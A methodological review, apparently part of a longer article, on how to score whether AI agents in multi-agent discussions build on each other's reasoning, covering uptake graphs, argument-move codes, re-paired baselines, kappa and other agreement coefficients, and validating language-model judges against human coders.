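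Analysts can automate parts of the process. *Exposing Chat Features through Analysis of Uptake between Contributions* describes rules that infer uptake in chat from timing, shared words and whether participants name each other. These rules would easily find the edge from turn 2 to turn 1, but would be less useful for distinguishing it from the edge between turns 4 and 3, where A does much more with a peer's contribution.

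### Looking for a response within three utterances

A simpler approach is to label what each utterance does and check whether a suitable response follows soon after. Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026), in *DELICHESS*, used this approach on 321 text-chat discussions in which small groups of people tried to solve chess puzzles. Annotators gave each of the 7,667 utterances one main function, such as proposing an answer, providing reasoning or agreeing. Zhu and colleagues then defined five pairs of a trigger and a qualifying response:

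| Trigger | Qualifying response |
|---|---|
| Exploring alternatives | Evaluation, critique or reasoning |
| Requesting reasoning | Reasoning |
| Providing reasoning | Agreement |
| Providing reasoning or critique | Coordinating the decision |
| Managing participation | A response about the task, or coordinating the decision |

A trigger counts as taken up if a different speaker makes a qualifying response within the next three utterances. Each trigger can count only once, but one response can count for several triggers. The uptake rate is the share of triggers taken up.

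This rule gives odd results for the pump discussion. If coders label turns 3 and 4 as reasoning, turn 5 as agreement and turn 6 as critique, B's bare agreement in turn 5 counts as uptake of both turn 3 and turn 4. A's use of the filter cost in turn 4 does not count as uptake of turn 3, because further reasoning is not a qualifying response to reasoning. C's critique in turn 6 does not count as uptake of turn 4 either. A different list of pairs could correct this, so the choice of pairs largely determines what the rate measures.

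Zhu and colleagues describe their results as temporal co-occurrences and warn that these don't establish that the trigger elicited the response. The problem would be worse with three AI agents that speak in a fixed order, since the next three utterances would always include one from each of the other two. If the agents agree often, nearly all reasoning will appear to receive uptake. In a debate where agents write simultaneously, the window may contain messages whose authors had not received the trigger. Recalculating the rate after shuffling the messages would give some idea of how much of the measured uptake arises by chance.

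### Codes for argument moves

Argument-move codes record the role a statement plays in an argument, for instance whether it makes a claim, supports one or objects to one. Lugini, Olshefski and colleagues (2020), in *Discussion Tracker*, describe a system that applies such codes to high-school discussions of literature. It codes three things separately:

- **Argument move:** whether a statement is a claim, evidence or an explanation.
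- **Specificity:** whether the statement is low, medium or high in specificity.
- **Collaboration:** whether a whole turn is new, agrees with an earlier turn, extends it, or challenges or probes it.

A turn can contain several argument moves but has only one collaboration code. In one discussion, a student agreed with a classmate about a grandfather in a story and claimed that the author also stresses the grandfather's appearance. The student cited descriptions of his eyes as evidence and explained how these let the reader know what he is feeling. The coders recorded a claim, evidence and an explanation, and gave the whole turn the collaboration code "extension".

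The collaboration code comes closest to measuring whether speakers build on each other, but it was harder to apply than the code for argument moves. Human coders had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.971 for argument moves but only 0.578 for collaboration. The automatic classifier reached 0.566 against the human collaboration codes in 18 discussions, but did poorly on agreement and challenges. The transcript also already specified which earlier turn each contribution addressed, and finding that turn is a large part of the problem when measuring deliberation between AI agents.

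The Conversational Argument Coding Scheme makes finer distinctions. Renee Meyers, David Seibold and other communication researchers developed it to study how groups argue while making decisions. Its main codes cover assertions and proposals, the reasoning that supports or develops them, signs of agreement, and disagreement. Other codes cover statements that frame or limit the discussion, and talk that isn't part of the argument.

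In this scheme, an objection denies that a statement is true, while a challenge raises a problem or question that the group must deal with before it can agree. Turn 6 is closer to a challenge, since C accepts A's arithmetic but questions the period it covers. A reply that the filters cost 50, not 100, would have been an objection. The distinction is useful for AI agents because the two moves call for different follow-up. Someone can check the price of a filter, but only the buyer can settle how long the pump has to last.

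Labels such as "extension" and "build on" can include contributions that contain no reasoning. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) includes a prompt for coding students' utterances with a language model, and "build on" is one of the codes. In one of the prompt's examples, a student remarks that everyone in the group is tall, a classmate replies with her height, and the first student then gives her own. Both statements of height count as "build on". The heights are relevant and new, but neither student engages with anyone's reasoning.

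### Turns 2, 3 and 5 compared

The next table shows how an uptake graph, Discussion Tracker's codes and the two-part rule for transactivity would probably treat three of the pump turns.

| Turn | Uptake graph | Discussion Tracker | Two-part rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: B credits A and repeats the argument | Edge to turn 1 | Claim and explanation; agree | Pass |
| 3: C reports the cost of filters | No firm edge back; turn 4 draws on it | Evidence; new | Fail |
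| 5: B agrees with everyone | Edge to turn 4 | Claim; agree | Fail |

Turns 2 and 5 look the same in the graph because each has one edge to an earlier turn. That is correct for uptake, but it does not show that turn 2 contains a reason and turn 5 does not. An analyst could label the edges to show the difference, but would then have to judge the reasoning, which measuring uptake does not require.

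Argument-move codes record the reason in turn 2, but they don't show that A had already given it. If ten agents repeated the same explanation, a count would show ten explanations. The collaboration code helps if the coder chooses "agree", but a coder who took B's "Building on" at face value might choose "extension". B would then get the same code as a student who had added evidence and an explanation. Researchers who apply argument codes to AI agents, as one study of essay scoring has done, therefore need a rule for coding repeated content.

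B's repetition in turn 2 passes the two-part rule, but C gets no credit for the filter cost in turn 3. Discussion Tracker at least codes that cost as new evidence, and the graph shows that A used it.

Suthers and colleagues see uptake as a step towards identifying more specific relationships, including transactive ones. A coder could use the graph to find which earlier turns a message draws on, and then code what the speaker does with each one. For turn 4, the coder would record that A integrates C's filter cost with the purchase price. For turn 5, they would record only that B accepts A's answer. For turn 3, they would have no earlier turn to code, but the edge linking it to turn 4 would still show that C supplied the fact that changed A's conclusion.

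## Scoring a discussion between AI agents, step by step

The procedure below combines uptake graphs and transactivity codes to score discussions between AI agents. Researchers have used its parts separately, but the combination is a proposal rather than an established instrument.

### From messages to scores

Coders need a log as well as a transcript. For each message, the log should show which earlier messages the agent had received, what role it was playing, and what it had answered before the discussion. Coding then takes four steps:

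1. Split each message into idea units. An idea unit is one claim together with any reason the agent gives for it.
2. Link each unit to the earlier units it uses, counting only those the agent had received or had written itself.
3. Code each unit for reference, for novelty and for what it does with a peer's reasoning.
4. Aggregate the codes by turn, by pair of agents and by discussion.

The turns in the pump discussion are short, but agents often write much longer ones. Suppose A had padded turn 4 out to six sentences:

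| Sentence in A's message | Earlier turns used | Reference to a peer | Novelty | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you both for these thoughtful points. | Not a unit | – | – | – |
| As B noted, X is cheaper to buy. | 1 (A's own) | In name only | No | Restates |
| C raises an important issue about filters. | 3 | Yes | No | None |
| Five years of filters bring X to 1,400, against 1,200 for Y. | 1 and 3 | Yes | Yes | Combines |
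| Y is also quieter. | None | No | Yes | None |
| I therefore recommend Y. | Position, recorded separately | – | – | – |

Only the fourth sentence is a transact. The second credits B with an argument that A itself made in turn 1, so a coder who relied on names would record a connection to the wrong agent. The fifth makes a new point unrelated to what B or C said.

A language model can split each turn into argument units. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) used one to divide each debate turn into one to four units and record each unit's claim, the reason for it and any evidence. Turns of four or five sentences yielded almost four units on average. Human auditors found that the model had captured all the major arguments in 99% of the English turns they checked.

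The extracted reasons were less reliable than the extracted claims. When Lai repeated the extraction on 30 debate topics with a second model, the number of units per English turn barely changed (3.8 against 3.6). But the first model left the reason field empty in 33% of the English units, and the second in only 1%. A reasoning score based on those fields would depend heavily on which model split the messages, so coders should judge the reasoning from the original message.

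To find the links, Lai compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and matched each unit to the most similar earlier one. This finds candidates quickly, but a unit can resemble an earlier one without using it, and a single nearest match would miss one of the two turns that A's five-year total is based on. A better test is to remove the earlier unit and check whether the new one is still supported. If several agents have made the same point, coders can link to its first appearance and note any other agent named in the message.

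The third step needs a few rules agreed in advance:

- A unit has reference if it uses a peer's unit. Coders also note whether the peer had offered reasoning or only an answer. A bare fact such as the filter cost can count as reasoning if it bears on the argument.
- A unit has novelty if it adds content that is not yet in the discussion. Coders flag anything that was already in the agent's own first answer.
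- The operation is nothing, a restatement, a request for more, or a transformation. Extending, testing and combining are all transformations.

Under a strict rule, a contribution counts as a transact only if it refers to a peer's reasoning, adds something, and transforms that reasoning. A looser rule could also count restatements and requests. If researchers keep the codes separate, they can report results under both rules without coding the transcript again.

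### Adding up the codes

The simplest way to score a turn is to call it transactive if at least one of its units is. This favours long messages. If each unit has a 20% chance of being coded transactive, independently of the others, a one-unit turn is scored transactive 20% of the time and a four-unit turn 59% of the time. Researchers comparing agents that write at different lengths should therefore also report the share of transactive units.

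Direction matters for pairs of agents, because A may build on C's reasoning while C ignores A's. The next table applies the strict rule to the original pump discussion. The second number in each cell is the number of turns the speaker wrote after receiving at least one message from the other agent.

| Speaker | Built on A | Built on B | Built on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| B | 0 of 2 | – | 0 of 1 |
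| C | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | – |

Turn 1 has no earlier message to build on, so the score for the whole discussion is two transactive turns out of five, or 40%. The table also shows that all the building took place between A and C, and none of it involved B. A discussion in which all three agents built on each other could have the same overall score.

Turns from one discussion depend on each other, so researchers should average over discussions rather than treat every turn as separate evidence. They also need several runs per question. In Lai's first run, the topic with the largest difference between Chinese and English debates in how far turns returned to earlier arguments had a gap of 0.102. In two repeat runs on that topic, the gap was 0.020 and 0.024.

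### Why agents' transcripts can look too connected

Several features of AI debates can raise these scores even when no agent has used another's reasoning. For example, agents often write at the same time, although the log prevents coders from linking messages written in the same round.

Agents also tend to receive the full transcript, so they can easily restate any part of it. A longer transcript also offers more chances for an accidental match. Lai's similarity scores rose during a debate as earlier arguments accumulated, and Lai's checks included comparing each unit with a fixed number of earlier ones. A transactivity score that rises from round to round may partly reflect the same effect.

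Assigned roles can determine much of what a coder finds. Wu, Zhang and Lu (2026), in *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds*, simulated groups of five students discussing classical Chinese poems, all running on GPT-4o but each with a different role. When the agents were told to think before speaking, 98% of the summariser's turns repeated earlier content and only 9% offered a new perspective, while 81% of the leader's turns offered one. A table of pairs from such a group would largely reflect the role instructions. Swapping roles between runs helps when the agents run on different models, but if they all run on the same model, the roles are the main difference between them.

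Coders can't infer what an agent did from its role either. Prakash warns that in long sessions, an agent assigned to challenge others may soften its objections or start making proposals.

Stock phrases of acknowledgement can also inflate the score. One of the simulated students wrote that it "strongly" agreed with two classmates and then quoted another line of poetry about seclusion. Under Wu and colleagues' scheme, this turn counts as both repetitive and new. Splitting it into units separates the agreement from the addition, but the coder still has to decide whether the new line develops the classmates' interpretation or simply follows it. If the score falls sharply when the coder deletes the acknowledgements and codes the messages again, it was mostly measuring politeness.

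The hardest problem is that agents often share one underlying model. Because they learned from the same data, they may reach the same idea independently. C might mention filters in round 1 and A might mention them in round 2, with a new calculation, because the model tends to bring up running costs whenever it compares pumps. A's message would seem to build on C's because it comes later and its content fits, but A may not have used C's message.

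### The re-paired baseline

Researchers who study how people come to talk alike have a related problem. Two people discussing the same thing will share words even if neither influences the other. The usual solution is to measure the word overlap between people who never spoke to each other.

In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) estimated how much people would repeat each other by chance in two collections of everyday British conversation. They kept each person's turns in order but replaced the partner's turns with random ones from elsewhere in the collection. Even these random pairings shared some words and sentence structures. After allowing for shared words, Healey and colleagues found that people repeated the structures of their partner's previous turn less than chance would predict. They suggest that people reuse each other's words in new structures to contrast,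 elaborate and correct.

Other studies have found more overlap in real conversations. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) reports that people aligned their sentence structures over the course of 650 telephone conversations. In *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* (2024), pairs of people who had talked about unfamiliar objects shared more expressions than artificial pairs did. This comparison matters because an object's appearance could have suggested the same expression to both people. These studies measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that we can't easily tell the size or direction of the effect from the raw overlap.

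In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI agents. They compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 pairs of people on a task in which one partner describes an abstract shape and the other has to find it among 20. They then built artificial pairs by matching rounds from different sessions in which the speakers described the same shape at a similar stage. People shared more labels with their real partners than with artificial ones, and the gap grew as the game went on. The agents' labels overlapped almost completely, but the overlap did not differ significantly between real and artificial pairs. Looking only at the real pairs would have suggested that the agents were adapting to each other.

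Their study concerns names for shapes and not arguments, and it tested one model. Using the method to correct transactivity scores is a proposal. It would work as follows:

1. Run the discussion several times on the same question, with the same models, instructions and speaking order.
2. Take a turn from one run. Replace the peer messages its author had received with the messages from the same stage of another run.
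3. Have coders score real and re-paired versions without telling them which is which.
4. Compare the share of turns coded as transactive in the two versions.

A re-paired version should replace all the peers' messages, since one peer may have repeated what another said. Coders will sometimes guess that a version is re-paired, for example when A refers to "C's filters" but the substituted message from C doesn't mention filters. A's message should then no longer count as linked to C's, so the mismatch is part of what the baseline measures, but it could also bias how coders code the rest of A's message.

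Suppose coders judge 60% of the real turns and 45% of the re-paired turns to be transactive. The excess is 15 percentage points. A corrected score expresses it as a share of the room left above the baseline:

*corrected score = (real − re-paired) / (1 − re-paired) = (0.60 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.27*

The formula follows from a model of how turns get coded. Let *g* be the share of turns that build on the particular messages the agent received. Suppose coders recognise all of these turns, and that the other turns look transactive by coincidence at the re-paired rate *b*. The observed rate is then *p = g + (1 − g)b*, and solving for *g* gives the corrected score. On these assumptions, about 27% of the turns build on a peer's reasoning, not 60%. Real coders will miss some cases, so the figure is better treated as an index than as a count.

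Researchers should also report the two original rates, because the same excess can produce very different corrected scores. Rates of 95% and 80% also differ by 15 points, but give a corrected score of 0.75. The correction becomes unstable near the top of the scale. With a baseline of 97%, a real rate of 99% gives 0.67 and one of 98% gives 0.33. The score can also be negative, as the result from Healey and colleagues suggests, and rounding negative values up to zero would bias the average.

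Detecting a 15-point excess also requires a fairly large sample. With 100 real and 100 re-paired turns, all assumed to be independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 29 points.

The choice of replacement messages determines what the baseline removes. Healey and colleagues took them from conversations on any topic. In a similar check, Lai compared arguments with those at the same point in debates on other topics. Neither method removes the similarity that comes from discussing the same question. In Lai's study, Chinese debates returned to earlier arguments more than English ones under all three embedding models, but subtracting the baseline reversed the difference under one of them.

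Even a baseline taken from other runs on the same question can correct too little. If the agents in one run are discussing running costs and those in another are discussing noise, a later message about running costs will fit its own run better, whether or not its author used a peer's argument. Matching runs in which the agents held the same positions at that stage would reduce this problem.

It can also correct too much. If C brings up filters in every run, A's five-year total would appear to build on C's message from any run, and the correction would count the link as coincidence even if A had relied on C's point. The baseline therefore measures how closely a turn fits the particular messages its author received. Wang and colleagues call their version a diagnostic check, not a causal test, and the same applies here.

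### What existing measures of agents' discussions record

Researchers have already analysed agents' transcripts in several ways. Most of their measures capture something weaker than building on reasoning.

Prakash's system has the most suitable categories. Agents label each move, for example as EXTEND, CHALLENGE or BRIDGE, and state its purpose and target, which can be a specific earlier contribution. If a move does not fit the format, the system rejects it and the agent must try again. The targets provide the links for the second step of the procedure, but the format check does not establish that the agents' labels or targets are accurate.

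Prakash tested the system on 45 tasks with four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another model rated the results out of 10. The system averaged 8.24, compared with 7.75 for free-form debate and 8.84 for a single agent. It used about 62 times as many tokens as the single agent. It did best on five tasks that required combining partial information from different perspectives, where it scored 9.56 and the single agent 9.25. The labels may not have been responsible for the system's performance, because a version without them scored 8.32 on 25 tasks, which was not a significant difference.

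Prakash's process measures also don't show whether agents built on each other's reasoning. They include counts of risks and objections in the output, and the single agent produced more of both than the group did (10.5 risks per task against 4.3, and 7.3 objections against 3.8). An agent can object to its own proposal, so a count of objections is not evidence that agents engaged with each other.

After the discussion, Wu and colleagues coded the agents' behaviour instead of relying on the agents' own labels. Two of their nine behaviour codes come close to transactivity. "Rebut" covers disagreeing with someone's opinion, and the scheme's example includes a reason. "Explain" covers answering another student's question. "Elaborate" is less useful because it covers both developing one's own view and building on what others said. Separate codes record whether a turn repeats earlier content and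 whether it offers something new, but not whether the new content uses the repeated content.

Across ten poetry tasks, instructions to think before speaking reduced repetitive turns from 16.3 to 9.9 per task and increased turns with a new perspective from 9.1 to 13.5. Rebuttals rose from 0.5 to 1.7 and explanations from 0.1 to 1.2, out of more than 20 student turns. The agents were instructed to attend to other students' main points and look for unique insights, which is much of what earns a good score under the codes. The increases show that the agents followed the instructions, but are weak evidence that the agents used each other's reasoning.

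Lai measured whether later turns return to earlier arguments. The study covered 71 debate topics in six languages, with four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) taking part in each eight-turn debate. For each turn, the score is an average over its argument units:

*turn score = average of each unit's highest similarity to any earlier unit*

The earlier units include the speaker's own. One of the highest scores, 0.997, was for two claims that differed only in whether art can be "assessed" or "evaluated" objectively. But a high-scoring unit can also develop or answer an earlier one. Lai had a language model label 200 pairs from the most similar tenth of the English and Chinese pairs. The model classed 36.5% as refinements or extensions, 35% as rebuttals or responses, and 28.5% as redundant restatements. In the pump discussion, B's repetition in turn 2 and C's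 criticism in turn 6 could both score high.

The score measures overlap with earlier content, so neither a high nor a low value shows that agents built on each other's reasoning. The labels for the 200 pairs come much closer to measuring transactivity, although a person checked only 20 of them. Asking each speaker to add something new also separated repetition from engagement. It lowered the similarity score by about 0.02 in both English and Chinese, but in English it raised another model's ratings of how well speakers addressed each other by 0.70 on a ten-point scale. In Chinese, the ratings rose by only 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

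The weakest measure of reasoning comes from a study of agents that were not in an organised debate. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum whose account holders are AI agents, with PTT, a Taiwanese forum used by people. The study used threads that began with a judgement about someone who was not taking part. A language model coded each reply as agreeing with the judgement, challenging it, adding something neutral or asking for more details.

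Among threads with at least one usable reply, 21.3% of the 61 agent threads contained a challenge, compared with 65.1% of the 169 human threads. After a reply agreed with the opening judgement, no challenge followed in 83.6% of the agent threads and 44.7% of the human ones. The gap remained when Hua and colleagues compared threads at equal depth. The two forums also differed in language and subject matter, and half of the sampled human threads came from a board about relationships.

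Hua and colleagues' result depended on whether they aggregated the codes by reply or by thread. Challenges made up 10.0% of the agents' relevant replies and 26.2% of the humans'. After they corrected for errors by the coding model, this gap could have been anywhere from no difference to a factor of 2.4. The difference in how many threads contained a challenge remained under every version of the correction.

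All these codes record stance, so "I agree with everyone" and a careful extension of someone's argument would both count as agreement, and a flat denial would count as a challenge. A forum with few challenges may have little critical discussion, but its agents could be building on each other's reasoning a great deal or not at all.

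## Agreement between coders, human and machine

Two careful coders can disagree about whether a turn extends a peer's argument or only restates it, so researchers have at least two people code the same turns independently and compare the results. They can check a model judge (a language model that codes or rates other agents' messages) the same way, using human codes as the standard.

The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of turns that both coders code the same way. It can be high by chance. Two coders who each label a random 90% of turns transactive will agree on about 82% of all turns.

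### Four coefficients

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Many researchers call values above 0.6 substantial and above 0.8 almost perfect, but these labels are only conventions. Kappa suits two coders and unordered categories, such as the five social modes.

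Weighted kappa suits cases where two coders use ordered categories. If the coders score each turn 0, 1 or 2 for how far it extends a peer's idea, ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 2 the same as one between 0 and 1. Weighted kappa counts the larger disagreement twice as heavily under linear weights and four times as heavily under quadratic weights, so researchers need to report which weights they used.

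Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

*alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance*

It allows any number of coders, missing codes, and ordered or unordered categories. It suits a project in which five coders divide up a large set of transcripts and only two of them code each turn.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical ratings, such as a seven-point rating of engagement. It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between turns rather than from differences between coders or random error. Researchers must decide whether a coder who always rates one point higher counts as disagreeing, and whether the coefficient describes one coder's ratings or the more reliable average of several coders' ratings.

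### When nearly every turn passes

Kappa depends on how common each code is as well as on how well the coders work. In both of the following invented sets of 100 turns, two coders agree on 90. In the first set, about half the turns are transactive:

| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 45 | 5 |
| Coder 1: no | 5 | 45 |

Each coder says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. In the second set, almost every turn passes:

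| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 90 | 5 |
| Coder 1: no | 5 | 0 |

Each coder now labels 95% of turns "yes", so chance agreement is 0.905. The coders agree on 90% of turns but never both label the same turn "no", and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

Kappa can fall when one category is much more common than the other, even if the coders' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two coders each correctly identify 95% of transactive turns and 95% of non-transactive turns, and make their mistakes independently. If half the turns are transactive, kappa is 0.81. If 95% of the turns are transactive, the coders agree just as often, but kappa is only 0.45.

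Transcripts of AI agents are especially likely to look like the second table, because debate prompts and access to every earlier message make the two-part rule easy to pass. When almost all turns get the top code, this ceiling effect means the score can't distinguish between agents or between discussions. There are also too few failing turns to show whether the coders can recognise one.

Reporting agreement separately for yes and no codes shows the problem. In the second table, the coders gave 190 yes codes in total, of which 180 matched, and ten no codes, none of which matched. Researchers could also add re-paired turns, which replace the messages the agent received with messages from another run, to give coders more turns that should be coded no. Kappa from this mixed sample would not be comparable with kappa from ordinary transcripts.

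### Finer codes for master's students

A stricter or finer set of codes can bring back the differences that a ceiling hides. Fiacco and colleagues took this approach when nearly 80% of their master's students' replies passed the two-part rule. They regrouped Berkowitz and Gibbs's transacts into three dimensions and had coders rate each one separately:

- **Active listening (0 or 1):** the writer paraphrases the classmate's idea or asks for clarification. "I think you make great points but there is one to add" scores 0, because it shows no understanding of the points.
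- **Idea extension (0 to 2):** the writer develops, applies or criticises the classmate's idea. One student opposed standardised tests because they disadvantage some applicants. A classmate replied that recommendation letters and essays favour wealthy applicants even more, and scored 2.
- **Challenging views (0 to 2):** the writer opposes the classmate's position clearly and strongly. Coders ignore whether the objection is relevant or well reasoned, since idea extension covers that.

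In the pump discussion, B's repetition in turn 2 would get credit only for active listening, and B's bare agreement in turn 5 would get no credit. Turn 4 would score on idea extension, and turn 6 on both idea extension and challenging views. Scoring active listening may not help much with AI agents, since they can paraphrase so easily.

Two raters coded 180 replies, with these results:

| Coefficient | Active listening | Idea extension | Challenging views |
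|---|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The intraclass correlations look best partly because they describe the average of the two raters. Fiacco and colleagues then had only one rater code the 910 replies used to train automatic detectors. The correlations for a single rater would be about 0.80, 0.77 and 0.83, and are therefore better measures of the quality of those codes.

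The team first tried James Fiacco and Carolyn Rosé's 2018 detector, then the best available. It had worked across several subjects but failed on data from the master's students. The next table compares it with three later versions. The detector figures are kappas for agreement with the human codes, and the top row repeats the human raters' weighted kappas, so the comparison is approximate.

| Coder | Active listening | Idea extension | Challenging views |
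|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2018 detector | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| With more varied pre-training text | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Also relating words within the input | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, a 2019 language model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The 2018 detector was pretrained on image descriptions before it was trained on transactivity, but the students wrote about abstract ideas. Pretraining on more varied text helped a little. RoBERTa was much better at detecting challenges to a view. Fiacco and colleagues attribute this to its use of word order, since moving a "not" can reverse the meaning of an objection.

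The 2018 detector matched phrases in a reply with phrases in the post it answered. Active listening improved most, from 0.31 to 0.72, when the detector instead used relationships among the words of its input. Fiacco and colleagues concluded that detection in these data depends on "how the response is formed, regardless of the context". A detector that learns what a transactive reply usually looks like can therefore agree well with human coders without checking whether the reply uses the peer's message. Pairing replies with messages they did not answer would expose this, because the detector would score the re-paired turns almost as highly as the real ones.

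### High agreement on a doubtful index

Human coders can agree very well on social modes, even in groups that include AI agents. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), 92 groups of three discussed which of twelve items would be most useful after a plane crash in a frozen wilderness. In 64 groups, one member was a GPT-5 agent posing as a person, with a supportive or contrarian manner. Participants correctly identified the agent less than 30% of the time.

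Two trained coders coded all 3,160 utterances without knowing which kind of group each came from. They read each utterance with the three before it and the three after it. Kappa was 0.920 for social modes, 0.900 for argument structure and 0.866 for epistemic reasoning. Among the social modes, integration had the lowest kappa, at 0.842. The five modes each made up between 11.6% and 32.9% of utterances, so prevalence was not a problem for kappa.

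These figures may be somewhat inflated. The coders had annotated 632 utterances together while learning the scheme, and they met regularly to resolve discrepancies. The material was also fairly easy to code. Many messages in a debate combine a paraphrase, a criticism and a new argument, but the GPT-5 agents typically wrote 16 to 18 words per message, which rarely left room for all three.

High agreement also doesn't show that a measure built from the codes is good. Yan and colleagues computed a transactivity index by assigning weights to the social modes and averaging them over a speaker's utterances. The weights are 1 for externalisation, 2 for elicitation, 3 for quick consensus, 4 for integration and 5 for conflict. Their definition of quick consensus includes paraphrase without modification, so both of B's turns in the pump discussion would score 3. A would score 1 for turn 1 and 4 for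 turn 4, and C would score 1 for turn 3 and 5 for turn 6. Two coders could agree on every code and still give B an average of 3, equal to C's and above A's 2.5, although B added nothing to the discussion.

### Language models as coders

*Searching for Transactivity in a Collaborative Chat* (2025) scored novelty and reference on separate scales in 21 dialogues between pairs of students working on a computational thinking assignment. ChatGPT reached acceptable agreement with human raters. Reference was fairly continuous, while novelty came in peaks and more often depended on one partner. Coders should therefore report agreement on each feature separately, because a high average could hide a coder that recognises the frequent references but misses the rare new ideas.

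Several other studies suggest that models have more trouble when a code depends on what someone said earlier. In *What do you say?*, Ocumpaugh, Wei and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to code interviews with children playing an educational version of Minecraft. They accepted a code for automation only if its kappa with human coders was above 0.7. GPT-4o passed on six codes, including open-ended questions (0.82) and explanations (0.78), and failed on these four:

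| Code | Human–human kappa | Human–GPT-4o kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up: asks a student to expand on an answer | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Process: asks about a student's thinking or strategy | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Reframing: restates part of what a student said | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Redirect: shifts away from the question | 0.76 | 0.39 |

The follow-up, reframing and redirect codes all require comparing an utterance with an earlier one. GPT-4o mostly applied these codes too freely. It found every follow-up question that the human coders had found, but they agreed with only 45% of its follow-up labels. A judge that overapplied transactivity codes in the same way would push agents' scores towards the maximum.

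One way to improve agreement is to identify the links between utterances first. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis*, Ravi, David and colleagues (2025) studied 12 conversations between people and an AI agent. Human coders traced each utterance back to the earlier one it replied to or extended, and reached a kappa of 0.89. GPT-4.1 reached only 0.10 when given a whole transcript at once, but 0.67 when it labelled one utterance at a time and was given the ten-utterance window around it and the earlier links.

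The team then tested whether links helped GPT-4.1 recognise utterances that elicit a response. With the whole transcript and no links, kappa was 0.05. Adding GPT-4.1's own links raised it to 0.63. A ten-utterance window gave 0.60 without links and 0.64 with them, so showing the model less text at a time achieved most of the improvement. In a debate between agents, a short window could leave out the message that a turn builds on, so links may help more there.

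Ravi and colleagues could not run this test on "build", the code closest to transactivity, because their human coders did not agree well enough on it. Kappa was 0.489 for "build" and 0.321 for "agree", compared with 0.881 for "elicit". The material was spoken and full of interruptions, and an utterance could have several codes, which may explain why agreement was so much lower than in the chat about the plane crash. Researchers cannot validate a model judge on a code until people can apply that code consistently.

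Tuning a prompt usually raises agreement, but part of the gain can be specific to the examples used for tuning. In *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to code physics students' group discussions. Improving the prompts and settings raised average kappa by 0.14. After tuning, kappa was at least 0.60 for three themes and 0.55 for metacognitive thinking, where students reflect on their own ideas and progress. Borse and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted the settings too closely to their 204 text segments.

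In *From Tool to Teammate* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents repeatedly rewrote the prompt that GPT-5.2 used to label students' chats with a tutoring system. Kappa reached 0.91 to 0.93 on the 80 sessions used for tuning, but the best agent's prompts averaged 0.78 on sessions held back from tuning. The paper describes this as matching human agreement, but the human coders had reached 0.89 over all three dimensions combined, and 0.78 was their figure for only one.

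The disagreements were useful because they led one of the agents to notice that human coders treated "I don't know" as a sign of engagement, which the codebook did not mention. A similar check of transactivity coding could reveal other unwritten habits, such as crediting any disagreement that sounds thoughtful.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 are well behind current models, so their kappas poorly predict a newer judge's. Studies still need held-out human codes, because no benchmark score shows whether a judge applies a particular codebook as its authors intended.

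### Checking a judge on agents' transcripts

To validate a model judge on AI transcripts, people first code a random sample of turns without seeing the judge's codes. The sample should include every model family in the discussions, because families differ in the length and tone of their turns and in how they acknowledge others, and the judge's mistakes may differ too. Researchers can use some of the human codes to improve the judge's prompt, but they need to set the rest aside until they have chosen the final prompt and judge.

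In one respect, AI transcripts allow a fairer comparison of human and machine coders than recordings of people do. In *Measuring Cognitive Engagement in Collaborative Discourse with an Extended ICAP Framework* (2026), human coders watched video as well as reading transcripts, while the models had only the text. The human coders could also discuss their disagreements. With AI agents, the only material to code is the messages and logs, and human and machine coders can both use all of it.

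When the judge and a human coder disagree, the mistake may be the human's. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), an outside reviewer settled such cases without knowing which code came from the AI. The reviewer saw the coders only as "Rater 1" and "Rater 2", with the labels swapped at random from one utterance to the next, and so could not side with the human by default.

A second model judge cannot replace human codes. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) warns that model coders often share an architecture and training data, which can make their answers converge too much and reinforce biases. For example, two judges might both wrongly code turn 2 as an extension because B wrote "Building on", and their agreement would still be perfect.

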